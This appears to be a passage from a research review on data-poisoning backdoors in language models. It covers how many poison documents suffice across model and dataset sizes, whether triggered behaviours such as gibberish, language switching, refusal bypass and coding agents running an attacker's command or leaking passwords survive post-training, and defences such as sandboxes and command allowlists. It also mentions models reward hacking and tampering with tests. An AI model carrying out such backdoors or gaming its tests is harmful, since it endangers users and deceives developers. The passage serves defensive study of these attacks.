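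Post-training can also weaken behaviour that a model learned from a description. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues (a different Hu) trained models on documents about an assistant that games its reward by scoring well while defeating the purpose of the task. The documents contained no examples of the behaviour, yet one model's rate of reward hacking rose from 4.1% to 7.2%. Post-training similar to that of a commercial model then removed the worst effects, including almost all attempts to tamper with the tests that graded the model's code. A general tendency may be easier to train away than one fixed command, but the result is a reason to doubt that the agent backdoor would stay at 92.7% after heavier post-training.

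The greater variety of the declarations could also be a simpler explanation than belief. They came in 50 styles and the demonstrations in only 20, at the same poison rate. A link between trigger and command may carry over more easily to a new format if it appears in more kinds of text, whether or not the model has learned anything like a belief. Hu and colleagues did not test the two designs with equal variety.

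### Less poison

The researchers also trained models with less poison, using declarations and one seed per setting. At poisoning rates of 0.01% and below, the 4-billion-parameter agent still produced the command, but rarely.

| Model size | Trigger | Training tokens | Poison documents | Poison rate | Pass@32 after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Rare | 100 billion | About 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |
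| 4 billion | Rare | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | Rare | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 4 billion | Ordinary | 100 billion | 250 | 0.00005% | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 1.7 billion | Ordinary | 40 billion | 2,500 | 0.001% | 0.0% |
| 600 million | Rare | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |

The 1.4% at the lowest rate for the rare trigger corresponds to 14 of 1,000 prompts and about 22 of 32,000 attempts. The same model never produced the command on these tasks without the trigger, so the effect is probably real, but it is tiny. The higher figure with less poison shows how noisy these single runs are. The first row uses the most successful of the three seeds at 0.1%, which exaggerates the drop to the second row.

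With 250 poisoned documents, the attack had a success rate of zero on all five agents that Hu and colleagues tested. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, the same number was enough to make models produce gibberish.

The low-rate runs did not include the most dangerous combination, the 4-billion-parameter agent with the ordinary trigger. Hu and colleagues tested that combination only with 250 poisoned documents, which had no effect, and at the full 0.1% rate (about 500,000 documents), which worked on more than nine prompts in ten. An attacker would need some number between those two. Someone could produce 250 documents in a weekend, but a search engine or data filter would probably detect an effort near the upper end.

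### How close this is to a real agent

The test agents did much less than commercial coding agents. They read one request and wrote one answer, with no chance to look at a result and try again. The researchers searched the answers for the attacker's command but did not run it. Instead, they had another model assess a sample. For declarations, it judged that 98.5% of the commands from the ordinary trigger and 93.7% from the rare one would work if pasted into a terminal.

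The reinforcement learning was also short and simple, with 200 tasks that each took a single command. A developer would use far more tasks, many requiring dozens of steps, and would usually add a mid-training stage before SFT. No one has tested a pretraining backdoor in a production pipeline like this.

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to realistic post-training, though not to realistic poisoning. The researchers fine-tuned a backdoor into finished coding models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, as a dishonest model supplier might. A comment in the code made the agent send a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. The researchers then trained the models on clean data for multi-step software tasks, first with SFT and then with GRPO on 1,600 tasks.

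| Model size | Before clean training | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

These are success rates for single attempts on 100 test cases, so one percentage point is one case. SFT removed most of the backdoor, but the longer reinforcement learning on harder tasks removed almost none of what was left. In a second test, with the trigger as early as possible in the task, the rate for the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during GRPO. Zhan and colleagues don't know why, or whether it would happen again. Their results make it less likely that GRPO failed to remove the pretraining backdoor only because Hu and colleagues used so little of it. They are weaker evidence about SFT, because a backdoor fine-tuned into a finished model may be easier to remove than one learned over a whole pretraining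 run.

Hu and colleagues did not try to plant a behaviour that adapts to the situation, such as a coding agent adding a different security flaw to each program it edits. Such a behaviour would be harder for a model to learn from poison documents and much harder to detect.

### Stopping the command

The first defence Hu and colleagues suggest is to control the training data by preferring trusted sources, giving anonymous web text less weight and screening for poison. They doubt that screening would be enough, because a filter would have to catch nearly all of the declarations. These look like normal technical writing, and with the ordinary trigger they don't contain an unusual string.

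Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check what the agent does. Whatever the trigger looks like, the agent has to run a particular command, and a developer can intervene at that point. A sandbox, an isolated environment with few permissions, limits the damage a script can do. The developer can also restrict the agent to a list of approved commands and servers, ask a person to confirm risky steps, or have a classifier screen each command first. Hu and colleagues did not test any of these defences against their backdoor.

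Classifiers are the least certain of these defences. *Malice in Agentland* (2026) studies agents that developers unknowingly build with poisoned fine-tuning data or from backdoored models. It reports that four guardrail models, which screen an agent's inputs or actions, failed to stop a backdoor that leaked users' private information in more than 80% of cases, and that a defence that inspects the model's weights also failed. Downloading and running an unknown script is easier to recognise as dangerous than a leak through a tool the agent normally uses. But people also install legitimate software this way, so a classifier that blocked every such command would interfere with setup work, where the ordinary trigger did best. A list of approved servers avoids this problem, because the attacker's command fails if the agent can't reach the attacker's address.

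## How much poison is needed as training sets grow?

An attacker seems to need a roughly fixed number of poison documents to plant a simple backdoor, whatever the size of the training set. Souly and colleagues planted the gibberish backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and 250 documents were enough at every size. If an attacker had to poison a fixed share instead, such as the 0.1% that Zhang and colleagues mostly used, Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion training tokens would require 5.9 billion tokens of poison. The 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, about 14,000 times fewer.

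This result comes from base models, however, and it may not hold for harder behaviours or for poisoning without a trigger.

### Training 72 models

Souly and colleagues trained models of four sizes from scratch on Chinchilla-optimal amounts of text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the optimal amount, for eight combinations of model and dataset size. For each combination, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poison documents at random positions and used three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

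Each poison document starts with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text from The Pile, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. Unlike the earlier version of this attack, this one uses no chat markers. To test the backdoor, the researchers gave each model 300 openings of documents it had not seen, with and without the trigger, and let it continue the text. They measured how much the trigger raised the average perplexity and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

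The table converts the number of documents into poison rates, using the average of 1,680 tokens per document.

| Model size | Training tokens | 100 documents (attack fails) | 250 documents (attack works) | 500 documents (attack works) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion | 0.0028% | 0.0070% | 0.014% |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0014% | 0.0035% | 0.0070% |
| 600 million | 24 billion | 0.00070% | 0.0018% | 0.0035% |
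| 2 billion | 20 billion | 0.00084% | 0.0021% | 0.0042% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00042% | 0.0011% | 0.0021% |
| 2 billion | 80 billion | 0.00021% | 0.00053% | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.00012% | 0.00030% | 0.00060% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00006% | 0.00016% | 0.00032% |

With 250 or 500 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. With 100, the attack never succeeded.

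These results rule out a fixed minimum poisoning rate. A rate of 0.0028% failed in a model with 600 million parameters, while a rate 17 times lower worked in the model with 13 billion. Even among models with 600 million parameters, 0.0028% failed on the smallest dataset while 0.0018% worked on the largest.

The perplexity figure is an average, so it doesn't show how often the trigger works. If gibberish continuations had a perplexity of 10,000, gibberish in just 2% of continuations would raise an ordinary average by 200. The share of gibberish answers, which Zhang and colleagues used, is easier to interpret.

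### How constant is the number?

The experiment used only three poison counts, so the minimum could be anywhere between 100 and 250 documents. It could also rise within that range as the dataset grows. Suppose the number of documents an attacker needs, N, grows as a power of the dataset size D:

N ∝ Dᵏ.

If the number of poisoned documents needed, N, grows as D^k, where D is the dataset size, then k = 0 means an attacker needs a fixed number of documents and k = 1 means a fixed fraction of the dataset. Between the smallest and largest datasets, D grew by a factor of 43 while N grew by a factor of less than 2.5, so k must be below ln 2.5 / ln 43, or about 0.24. Even at this upper limit, an attacker facing ten times as much data would need only about 1.7 times as many documents.

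The learning curves suggest that k is closer to zero. Souly and colleagues compared models that had completed the same fraction of their training and so had seen the same number of poison documents. The backdoor appeared at a similar point in training for every model size, especially in the runs with 500 poison documents.

But model size and dataset size mostly grew together in this experiment. Larger models learn more from each example, which may have offset the extra clean text. Only the runs on half and twice the usual data vary dataset size independently of model size, and they span a factor of four. For a fixed model size, the same calculation gives a much weaker limit, k < 0.66. This matters because developers now train small models on much more data than the Chinchilla-optimal amount. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 800 tokens per parameter.

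No other group appears to have published a larger test of a fixed poison count by October 2026.

### A backdoor that switches language

Souly and colleagues tested a second behaviour in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, by resuming its pretraining from a published checkpoint. In each poison document, a German translation replaces the 300 tokens after the trigger. The model therefore has to continue the text sensibly in German, a more specific change than producing random tokens.

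Each training step updates Pythia's parameters using one batch of 1,024 text sequences. The researchers filled 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch with poison, and inserted such a batch at every step, every second step or every fifth step. Success rates were similar in runs that had trained on the same number of poison documents, although their poison rates differed widely. Souly and colleagues give the range of poison rates as 0.1% to 5%, but the settings they list imply 2% to 50%. They also give the length of these runs as 100 steps in one place and 300 in another. Neither discrepancy affects the comparison between runs.

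The model needed more poison documents in total when each poisoned batch contained more of them. The researchers suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and 500 poison documents in one batch still produce only one update. The effect would hardly matter in a real attack. At Pythia's batch size, the data for the 13-billion-parameter model would fill about 124,000 batches, so 250 documents at random positions would almost all land in separate ones.

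In another test, the researchers took three Pythia checkpoints, from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches into the original training, and trained each on batches made entirely of poison. At the same learning rate, all three switched language reliably after four batches. The last checkpoint had already trained on four times as much clean text as the first, but this didn't protect it.

Four of these batches contain about 4,100 poison documents, roughly 16 times the 250 that were enough for gibberish. This means that 250 is not a general minimum for backdoors, though a language switch may not need that much more poison, because poison packed so densely is inefficient.

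### Forgetting during clean training

When poison documents appear at random positions in the training data, clean text follows each of them, and the model may partly forget what it learned. To measure this, Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia until the trigger worked almost every time, then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The trigger's success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had arranged the poison. With one arrangement, the rate fell faster at first than with another but was higher after 3,000 steps. They tried only three arrangements and drew no conclusion about which produces the longest-lasting effect.

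They also trained the model on five batches of pure poison near the end of pretraining, then on clean text for the roughly 1,000 steps left in the original schedule. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so it would drop about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000.

Slow forgetting could help explain why the number of documents matters more than the rate. As a simple illustration, suppose each poison document adds an amount a to the backdoor's strength, and each training step removes a small fraction λ of that strength. If N documents are spread evenly over T steps, the final strength is

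S ≈ aN × (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT).

When λT is small, this is close to aN, so only the number of poison documents matters. When λT is large, it is close to aN/(λT), so the number of poison documents per step matters, and a longer run weakens the backdoor. For example, if each step removes one millionth of the strength, a run of 100,000 steps would preserve 95% of the effect, but a run of 10 million steps would preserve only 10%. A fixed count may therefore work only up to a certain length of training. However, the formula assumes a constant rate of forgetting. The logarithmic decline in Pythia slowed over time, which would make old poison last longer.

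Fine-tuning removed the language switch much faster than clean web text did. The researchers trained the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the attack's success rate fell to almost zero with or without earlier SFT on 52,000 general instructions. This remedy was unusually direct because the examples taught the opposite of the planted behaviour. A developer who didn't know about the backdoor would have no reason to include them. Souly and colleagues did not post-train any of their gibberish models, so their statement that the pretraining attacks did not persist is based only on the language-switch results.

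### The same pattern in fine-tuning

The researchers also varied the amount of clean data in SFT, this time with a backdoor that bypasses refusals. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a mix of harmless instructions and harmful requests, half of which contained the trigger. Harmful requests with the trigger were paired with harmful answers, and those without it were paired with refusals. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack's success rate, which depended mainly on the number of poison examples.

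They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public interface, and it showed the same pattern but needed more poison. When they taught it to answer in German after the trigger, the success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poison examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest. This fits earlier work. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reviews fine-tuning attacks and reports that tens of poison examples, often less than 1% of the data, are commonly enough.

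To estimate how much the clean data matters, Souly and colleagues used a program that searches for simple formulas matching the results. For Llama it found

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poison examples. Solving this for a success rate of 80% gives about 30 poison examples for n = 1,000, 32 for n = 10,000 and 34 for n = 100,000. In this formula, the number needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of n, which is hardly any growth at all.

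The formula captures the trend better than it predicts exact numbers. The equivalent formula for GPT-3.5-turbo predicts 80% success with 32 to 37 poison examples, well below the 50 to 90 the researchers observed. They also warn that many other formulas would fit their data, and that small changes to the data could produce a different one.

Other settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. With GPT-3.5-turbo and a dataset of 1,000 examples, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poison examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. Data order also mattered. When all the poison came at the start, later clean training mostly removed the backdoor from Llama. When it all came at the end, 100 examples were enough for the attack to work at a constant learning rate, but the attack failed when the learning rate shrank towards zero during training. So the number of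 poison documents an attacker needs may stay the same as the dataset grows but can still differ greatly between training setups.

### Why clean text dilutes a backdoor so little

Almost no clean document contains a rare trigger, so clean text rarely contradicts the poison. Clean training can still weaken the backdoor as a side effect of other parameter changes, as the slow decay in Pythia shows.

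Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models also make up for their larger datasets by learning from fewer examples. They cite Kaplan and colleagues (2020), who found this in ordinary training, and Bowen and colleagues (2024), who found that larger models were more vulnerable to poisoned fine-tuning. If this is the main reason the required number of poison documents stays constant, a small model trained for a very long time should be harder to poison than a large one trained on the same data. If the main reason is instead that clean text hardly affects the trigger, both models should need similar numbers.

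Adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on small sets of poisoned examples that failed to produce a backdoor by themselves. The same examples produced a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task in the same format. This happened in both language models and an image classifier. They used a toy model to explain why. If every training example contains both the trigger and the bad behaviour, the data doesn't show whether the behaviour depends on the trigger, the task or the format. Clean examples have the same task and format but neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour, so training on them as well links the behaviour to the trigger.

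Something similar may happen in pretraining. Souly and colleagues' poison documents start with ordinary text from The Pile, and thousands of clean documents start in the same way but continue normally. The model can learn from these clean documents that only the trigger leads to gibberish. But Clarke and colleagues studied fine-tuning, and nobody has measured this effect in pretraining.

### Documents or tokens?

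The documents in these studies differ in length, so the same number of documents can contain different amounts of text. The table compares the smallest amounts of poison that worked with the largest amounts below them that did not.

| Study and behaviour | Poison tokens | Poison documents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, gibberish | 1 million (0.001% of 100 billion) | Not stated | Clear effect after SFT and DPO |
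| Zhang and colleagues, gibberish | 100,000 (0.0001%) | Not stated | No clear effect |
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish | 420,000 | 250 | Works in base models |
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish | 168,000 | 100 | Fails in base models |
| Hu and colleagues, agent command | 500,000 (0.0005% of 100 billion) | 2,500 | 1.4% of prompts in 32 attempts, after GRPO |
| Hu and colleagues, agent command | 50,000 (0.00005%) | 250 | 0% |

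The two gibberish experiments agree well in tokens. Together they place the minimum between 168,000 and 420,000, if post-training doesn't change it.

Hu and colleagues' documents average only 200 tokens, so their 250 documents contained about an eighth as much text as the 250 that worked for gibberish. This may partly explain why they failed. The behaviour was also harder to teach, and the models went through full post-training. No study has varied the length of the documents while keeping their number fixed, so it's unclear whether an attacker should care about the number of documents or the total amount of text.

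Estimates of how difficult a real attack is depend on whether the attacker needs a certain number of poisoned documents or a certain number of poisoned tokens. In their HalfLife analysis, Graf and colleagues estimated that about 0.13% of the pages in a large web crawl would carry a planted comment into the training data. Many pages accept no comments, and text extraction and filters remove most of the rest. At that rate, an attacker would have to try to comment on about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the dataset. But these comments average 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens. If the attacker needs 420,000 tokens rather than 250 documents, 8,400 comments would have to reach the dataset, and the attacker would have to try about 6.5 million pages. Filters would probably also remove a larger share of gibberish comments than of the natural-sounding ones in this estimate.

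### Does a fixed number work for harder behaviours?

Anthropic limits its constant-number claim to simple backdoors. The agent backdoor is the best available test of whether the claim holds for a harder one, because Hu and colleagues kept the number of poison documents with the rare trigger at 50,000 across three model sizes. They trained each model on about 25 tokens per parameter. After post-training, the backdoor worked in at least one of 32 attempts on 0.6% of prompts at 600 million parameters, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion.

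These results fit neither a constant effect nor steady dilution. Each comes from a single training run, and chance differences between runs were large. Three other models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on a larger dataset with ten times as many poison documents, did worse than the one here, with success on at most 9.4% of prompts. Repeating the three runs with several seeds would show whether the number of poison documents still determines success when the behaviour is harder.

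### General damage depends on the rate

Poison can also make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied this kind of damage, which involves no trigger and no particular target. They trained poisoned and clean models in the style of OLMo and compared their perplexity P on clean text. With ε for the poison rate, the relative damage was approximately

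Δ = P(poisoned) / P(clean) − 1 ≈ C × εᵃ,

where C and a depend on the model's size and how far its training has progressed. They used higher poison rates than the backdoor studies, since they wanted to measure overall quality.

The exponent a was not a whole number, which is surprising. A well-trained model is near the minimum of its loss on clean text, and a small shift away from a smooth minimum raises the loss in proportion to the square of the shift. Poison at rate ε should shift the model by an amount proportional to ε, so the damage should grow with ε², giving a = 2.

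Halder and colleagues explain other exponents with heavy-tailed data, in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. Limiting the influence of extreme examples reduces the effect of poison but loses some of that information. In a simplified, exactly solvable regression problem, the best balance gives a = q/(q + 2) when the number of parameters grows in proportion to the data, and a = 2 − 2/q when data are plentiful, where a larger q means fewer extreme examples. For q = 4, the exponents are 0.67 and 1.5.

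If the amount of poison stays fixed while the dataset grows tenfold, the poisoning rate falls to a tenth. The damage would then fall to about 21% of its original level with the first exponent and 3% with the second. General damage should therefore fade as training sets grow, unlike a simple backdoor. The link from the regression problem to language models is only a hypothesis, but the measured power law supports the same conclusion for the models trained in the study.

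### Poisoned preferences in base models

Shifted product preferences lie between these cases because they have no trigger but concern a narrow subject. Jia and colleagues found that models' agreement with false medical claims followed the share of supporting documents more closely than their number. Graf and colleagues' base models show a different pattern. The table sorts all 15 of their models with chat-style poison by the number of poison tokens, calculated from about 40 training tokens per parameter.

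| Poison tokens | Models (poison rate) | Shift in base model | Shift after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000–104,000 | 65, 150 and 260 million (0.001%) | 3.0–6.5 points | 1.8–4.2 points |
| 260,000–520,000 | 65 million (0.01%); 709 million and 1.3 billion (0.001%) | 9.5–11.2 | 1.5–5.5 |
| 600,000–1.04 million | 150 and 260 million (0.01%) | 15.1–16.0 | 2.9–5.3 |
| 2.6–5.2 million | 65 million (0.1%); 709 million and 1.3 billion (0.01%) | 17.6–18.7 | 2.7–7.4 |
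| 6–52 million | 150, 260 and 709 million and 1.3 billion (0.1%) | 19.0–20.7 | 0.9–5.6 |

In the base models, groups with more poison tokens had larger shifts, with no overlap between the groups' ranges. Models with similar amounts of poison had similar shifts even when their poison rates differed tenfold. The poison rate predicts the shift less well, since shifts in models at 0.001% ranged from 3.0 to 11.2 points. This suggests that a roughly fixed amount of poison may be enough for some untriggered poisoning too.

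The evidence is weaker than for gibberish because Graf and colleagues trained every model with the same ratio of training text to parameters. Souly and colleagues partly separated the effect of clean text from that of model size by training some models on half or twice the usual amount of text.

After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the amount of poison no longer predicts the size of the shift. The 709-million-parameter model, trained on 28 million poison tokens, kept a shift of 0.9 points, while the 260-million-parameter model, trained on 104,000 poison tokens, kept a shift of 4.2 points.

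## Why do some poisoned behaviours survive post-training?

A backdoor seems to survive when clean post-training provides little training signal to change the model's response to the trigger. This is often the case because clean data doesn't contain the trigger. But this can't be the whole explanation, because clean SFT has removed most of the effect of some backdoors without showing the model their triggers. The outcome also depends on how firmly the model learned the behaviour, how much each training stage changes the model, and how researchers test for the behaviour.

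| Behaviour | Planted in | Post-training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish (Zhang and colleagues) | Pretraining | SFT, DPO | Survives, on up to 100% of prompts |
| Prompt leakage (Zhang and colleagues) | Pretraining | SFT, DPO | Survives |
| Bypassed refusals (Zhang and colleagues) | Pretraining | SFT, DPO | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Shifted preferences (Zhang and colleagues) | Pretraining | SFT, DPO | A bias remains |
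| Shifted preferences (Graf and colleagues) | Pretraining | SFT | 4–40% of the shift remains at 0.1% poison |
| False medical statements (Alber and colleagues) | Pretraining | Instruction fine-tuning | Harmful answers remain |
| Language switch (Souly and colleagues) | Resumed pretraining | SFT that teaches the opposite | Almost disappears |
| Agent command, prose poison (Hu and colleagues) | Pretraining | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Survives, on up to 92.7% of prompts in 32 attempts |
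| Agent command, dialogue poison (Hu and colleagues) | Pretraining | SFT, DPO, RLVR | At most 3.2% of prompts in 32 attempts |
| Agent leaks passwords (Zhan and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | SFT, RLVR | Falls from 100% to 7–20% |
| Flaws in code (Hubinger and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning for safety | Survives |

Researchers have tested some of the explanations below by changing one factor and measuring the result, but mainly in models backdoored through fine-tuning. The pretraining studies include no such tests of why a behaviour lasts, so their results are consistent with the explanations but don't confirm them.

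### Training without the trigger

A toy model shows why clean data may leave a backdoor alone. Suppose the log-odds of the bad behaviour are

z = w + u·t,

where t is 1 if the trigger is in the input and 0 if it isn't. The parameter u holds the trigger's effect, and w holds everything that inputs with and without the trigger have in common. The probability of the bad behaviour is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). On a clean example the model should behave normally, so the loss is −log(1 − σ(z)), with the gradients

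∂L/∂w = σ(z) and ∂L/∂u = t·σ(z).

Without the trigger, t = 0, so the gradient for u is exactly zero and clean training can change only w. If the model already behaves normally on clean inputs, σ(z) is close to zero, so the gradient for w is also tiny.

The table applies this to four cases. All the numbers are invented.

| Behaviour | w before → after | u | Probability with the trigger, before → after |
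|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | −7 → −9 | 14 | 99.9% → 99.3% |
| Answering harmful requests, weak trigger | 2.2 → −4.6 | 1 | 96% → 3% |
| Answering harmful requests, strong trigger | 2.2 → −4.6 | 14 | Over 99.9% → over 99.9% |
| Product preference, no trigger | 1 → 0.2 | – | 73% → 55% |

In the first row, w would have to fall to −14 before the trigger failed half the time. But the gradient for w is only 0.0009 at −7 and 0.0001 at −9, so w almost stops falling long before it reaches −14.

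Refusal training lowers w much more, because a base model that answers 90% of harmful requests (w = 2.2) gets a large gradient from every example of a refusal. This plausibly explains why the jailbreak backdoor failed, since its safety training covered the same kinds of request as the poison. However, in the third row a strong trigger survives refusal training. The jailbreak trigger must therefore also have had a weak effect on compliance, either because the poison provided little training signal for it or because the models weren't capable enough to write coherent harmful answers.

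The last row has no separate parameter for a trigger, so any training that affects product comparisons acts on the preference directly. This fits the large losses that Graf and colleagues measured after SFT. It doesn't explain why Zhang and colleagues still found a bias after both SFT and DPO, unless their clean data contained too little about the products to correct the bias.

### Why clean data can still weaken a backdoor

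In a real network, every weight that helps produce the attacker's output also helps produce normal answers, so an update on clean text can change both.

Zhan and colleagues describe this with a first-order approximation. Let L_bd be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model reliably produces the attacker's output after the trigger. Let G_bd be its gradient and G_cl the gradient of the loss on clean data. One clean update with learning rate η moves the parameters by −ηG_cl, which changes the backdoor loss to

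L_bd(after) ≈ L_bd(before) − η G_bd · G_cl.

If the dot product is zero, the update doesn't change the backdoor. If it is negative, the backdoor loss rises and the backdoor gets weaker. In the toy gibberish example, the dot product is about −0.0000008, so clean training has almost no effect on the backdoor.

The researchers measured both parts of this formula in three coding models after fine-tuning each on about 2,300 pairs of examples and before clean SFT. One example in each pair contained the trigger and a command that sends passwords to the attacker, and the other had the same context without the trigger, followed by a normal response. The table gives the backdoor loss, calculated from their logarithmic scores, and "compatibility", the dot product divided by the length of G_bd.

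| Model size | Backdoor loss before SFT | Compatibility | Success before → after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.00007 | −0.121 | 100% → 8% |
| 7 billion | 0.00002 | −0.079 | 100% → 20% |
| 30 billion | 0.00005 | −0.135 | 100% → 7% |

All three compatibilities are negative, so the formula predicts that clean training weakens every backdoor, even though the trigger never appears in the clean data. The 7-billion-parameter model had the lowest backdoor loss and the compatibility closest to zero, and its backdoor survived best. The success rate before SFT does not predict this, because it was 100% in every model.

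Three models are too few to separate the effects of backdoor strength and compatibility, so Zhan and colleagues made many variants of one backdoored model. Among variants with compatibility close to zero, the backdoor's success rate after SFT ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoors to as high as 95% for the strongest. Among variants with similar strength, survival generally rose with compatibility, though not at every step.

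These comparisons come closest to a causal test of why a backdoor survives SFT, but the changes to the model did not fully isolate either factor. The formula also describes a single small update, whereas SFT involved 3,000 updates. Zhan and colleagues leave open how much each factor contributes by itself.

A separate experiment on the 7-billion-parameter model shows that training on new clean examples weakened the backdoor more than repeating old ones. After the main SFT run, another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 examples lowered the backdoor's success rate only from 20% to 17%. The researchers then continued training from a checkpoint near the end of this run. The rate stayed at 16% for 800 more updates on the same examples, but fell to 2% after 3,100 updates on 4,871 new ones.

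This is what we'd expect if clean training weakens a backdoor only while the training is still changing the model. Examples that a model has already learned produce small gradients, so repeating them leaves whatever remains of the backdoor mostly intact. But the result doesn't prove that novelty made the difference, because the new examples recorded failed attempts at software tasks while the original ones recorded successes, and the two runs differed in length.

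Survival also varied with how the researchers divided their data. In an earlier version of the experiment, the data sets for planting the backdoor, clean training and testing partly overlapped. After the same training procedure, the backdoor's success rate was 40% at 7 billion parameters and 49% at 3 billion, compared with 20% and 8% in the later version. The comparisons of strength and compatibility also used the earlier division. A figure such as "SFT removes 80% of a backdoor" therefore describes one combination of model and data, and may be far off for another.

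Clean data has a stronger effect when it teaches the opposite of the planted behaviour, as it did for Souly and colleagues' language switch.

No one has published these gradient measurements for a backdoor that a model learned in pretraining. They could show whether gibberish survives so well because its link to the trigger is very strong or because clean answers hardly interfere with it. A third possibility is that gibberish is easier to produce successfully, since a few unexpected tokens don't spoil a string of random characters. By contrast, a model that samples a 20-token command and gets each token right with a probability of 95% produces the whole command only 36% of the time.

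### Why later stages change so little

In the agent experiments, DPO and reinforcement learning hardly affected the backdoor that remained after SFT. One reason may be that these stages hardly changed the model's parameters.

These runs use the AdamW optimiser, which moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at most per update. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of updates therefore gives a crude upper limit on a parameter's total movement. The table compares this limit across stages, using the published settings. Hu and colleagues' update counts are calculated from their dataset and batch sizes.

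| Study and stage | Updates | Highest learning rate | Limit on movement, relative to SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, SFT | About 11,200 | 0.00004 | 1 |
| Hu and colleagues, DPO | About 220 | 0.000001 | About 1/2,000 |
| Hu and colleagues, GRPO | About 250 | 0.00002 | About 1/90 |
| Zhan and colleagues, SFT | 3,000 | 0.00005 | 1 |
| Zhan and colleagues, GRPO | 150 | 0.0000005 | About 1/2,000 |

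Small changes to a model's weights can still change its behaviour considerably. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, GRPO made the agents much more accurate at writing ordinary commands, so a lack of change in the model can't fully explain why the backdoor survived. The training improved the behaviour that the reward measured, which didn't include the backdoor.

The poisoned behaviour was almost certain to survive GRPO, which lowers the probability of an output only if the model produces that output during training and it scores poorly. The agents in both studies practically never produced the attacker's command without the trigger, and the training tasks didn't contain the trigger, so GRPO had almost no bad commands to penalize.

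Both explanations predict the same result, and neither study distinguishes between them. A developer could do so by comparing a much longer GRPO run on clean tasks with a short run that includes the trigger. If the short run removed the backdoor and the long one didn't, the missing trigger would be the main cause of the backdoor's survival.

Reinforcement learning may even strengthen a backdoor. In the earlier version of Zhan and colleagues' experiment, the rate for the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 51% to 70% when the trigger came early in the task. The standard error of that difference is about 7 points, so the choice of test cases is unlikely to explain it. Chance variation between training runs might, and the rise was much smaller when the trigger appeared at a random position. The rise from 6% to 12% in their largest model could easily be chance, since there were only 100 test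 cases.

### Behaviours that appear only after SFT

Post-training can also bring out a backdoor that tests on the base model missed. This happened with Hu and colleagues' agents. The test missed the backdoor in the base models because they had not yet learned the chat template it used.

We can split the probability of the command into two parts:

P(command) = P(acts as an agent) × P(command | acts as an agent).

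Suppose a base model acts as an agent in 5% of its answers and gives the attacker's command in 80% of those. The command then appears in 4% of all answers. If SFT makes the model act as an agent in every answer but weakens the link between trigger and command, so that only 50% of those answers contain the command, the measured success rate still rises from 4% to 50%.

These invented numbers are close to the real ones. With the ordinary trigger and prose poison, the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate per attempt rose from 3.8% to 48.7% during SFT. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a retention of almost 13, but this doesn't mean that SFT made the backdoor 13 times stronger.

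The base models also differed more than the averages suggest. In one of the three runs at this size, the base model already produced the command on 85.0% of prompts in 32 attempts, compared with 1.3% and about 4% in the other two. An unfamiliar chat template therefore didn't always hide the backdoor.

SFT must have removed part of the effect in some runs. All three of the smallest base models, with 600 million parameters, produced the command on at least 3.0% of prompts in 32 attempts. After SFT, the rate in one of these runs was 0.2%.

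Graf and colleagues tested each base model in its poison's own format and found large shifts, which supports the idea that the test format determines what researchers can see. Researchers could check this for agents by giving the base models the start of a technical document that resembles the prose poison and seeing whether they complete it with the attacker's command. Hu and colleagues report no such test.

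### Does prose last longer than dialogue?

Hu and colleagues suggest that prose poison worked better than sample dialogues because clean conversations overwrite an imitated response but don't correct a belief.

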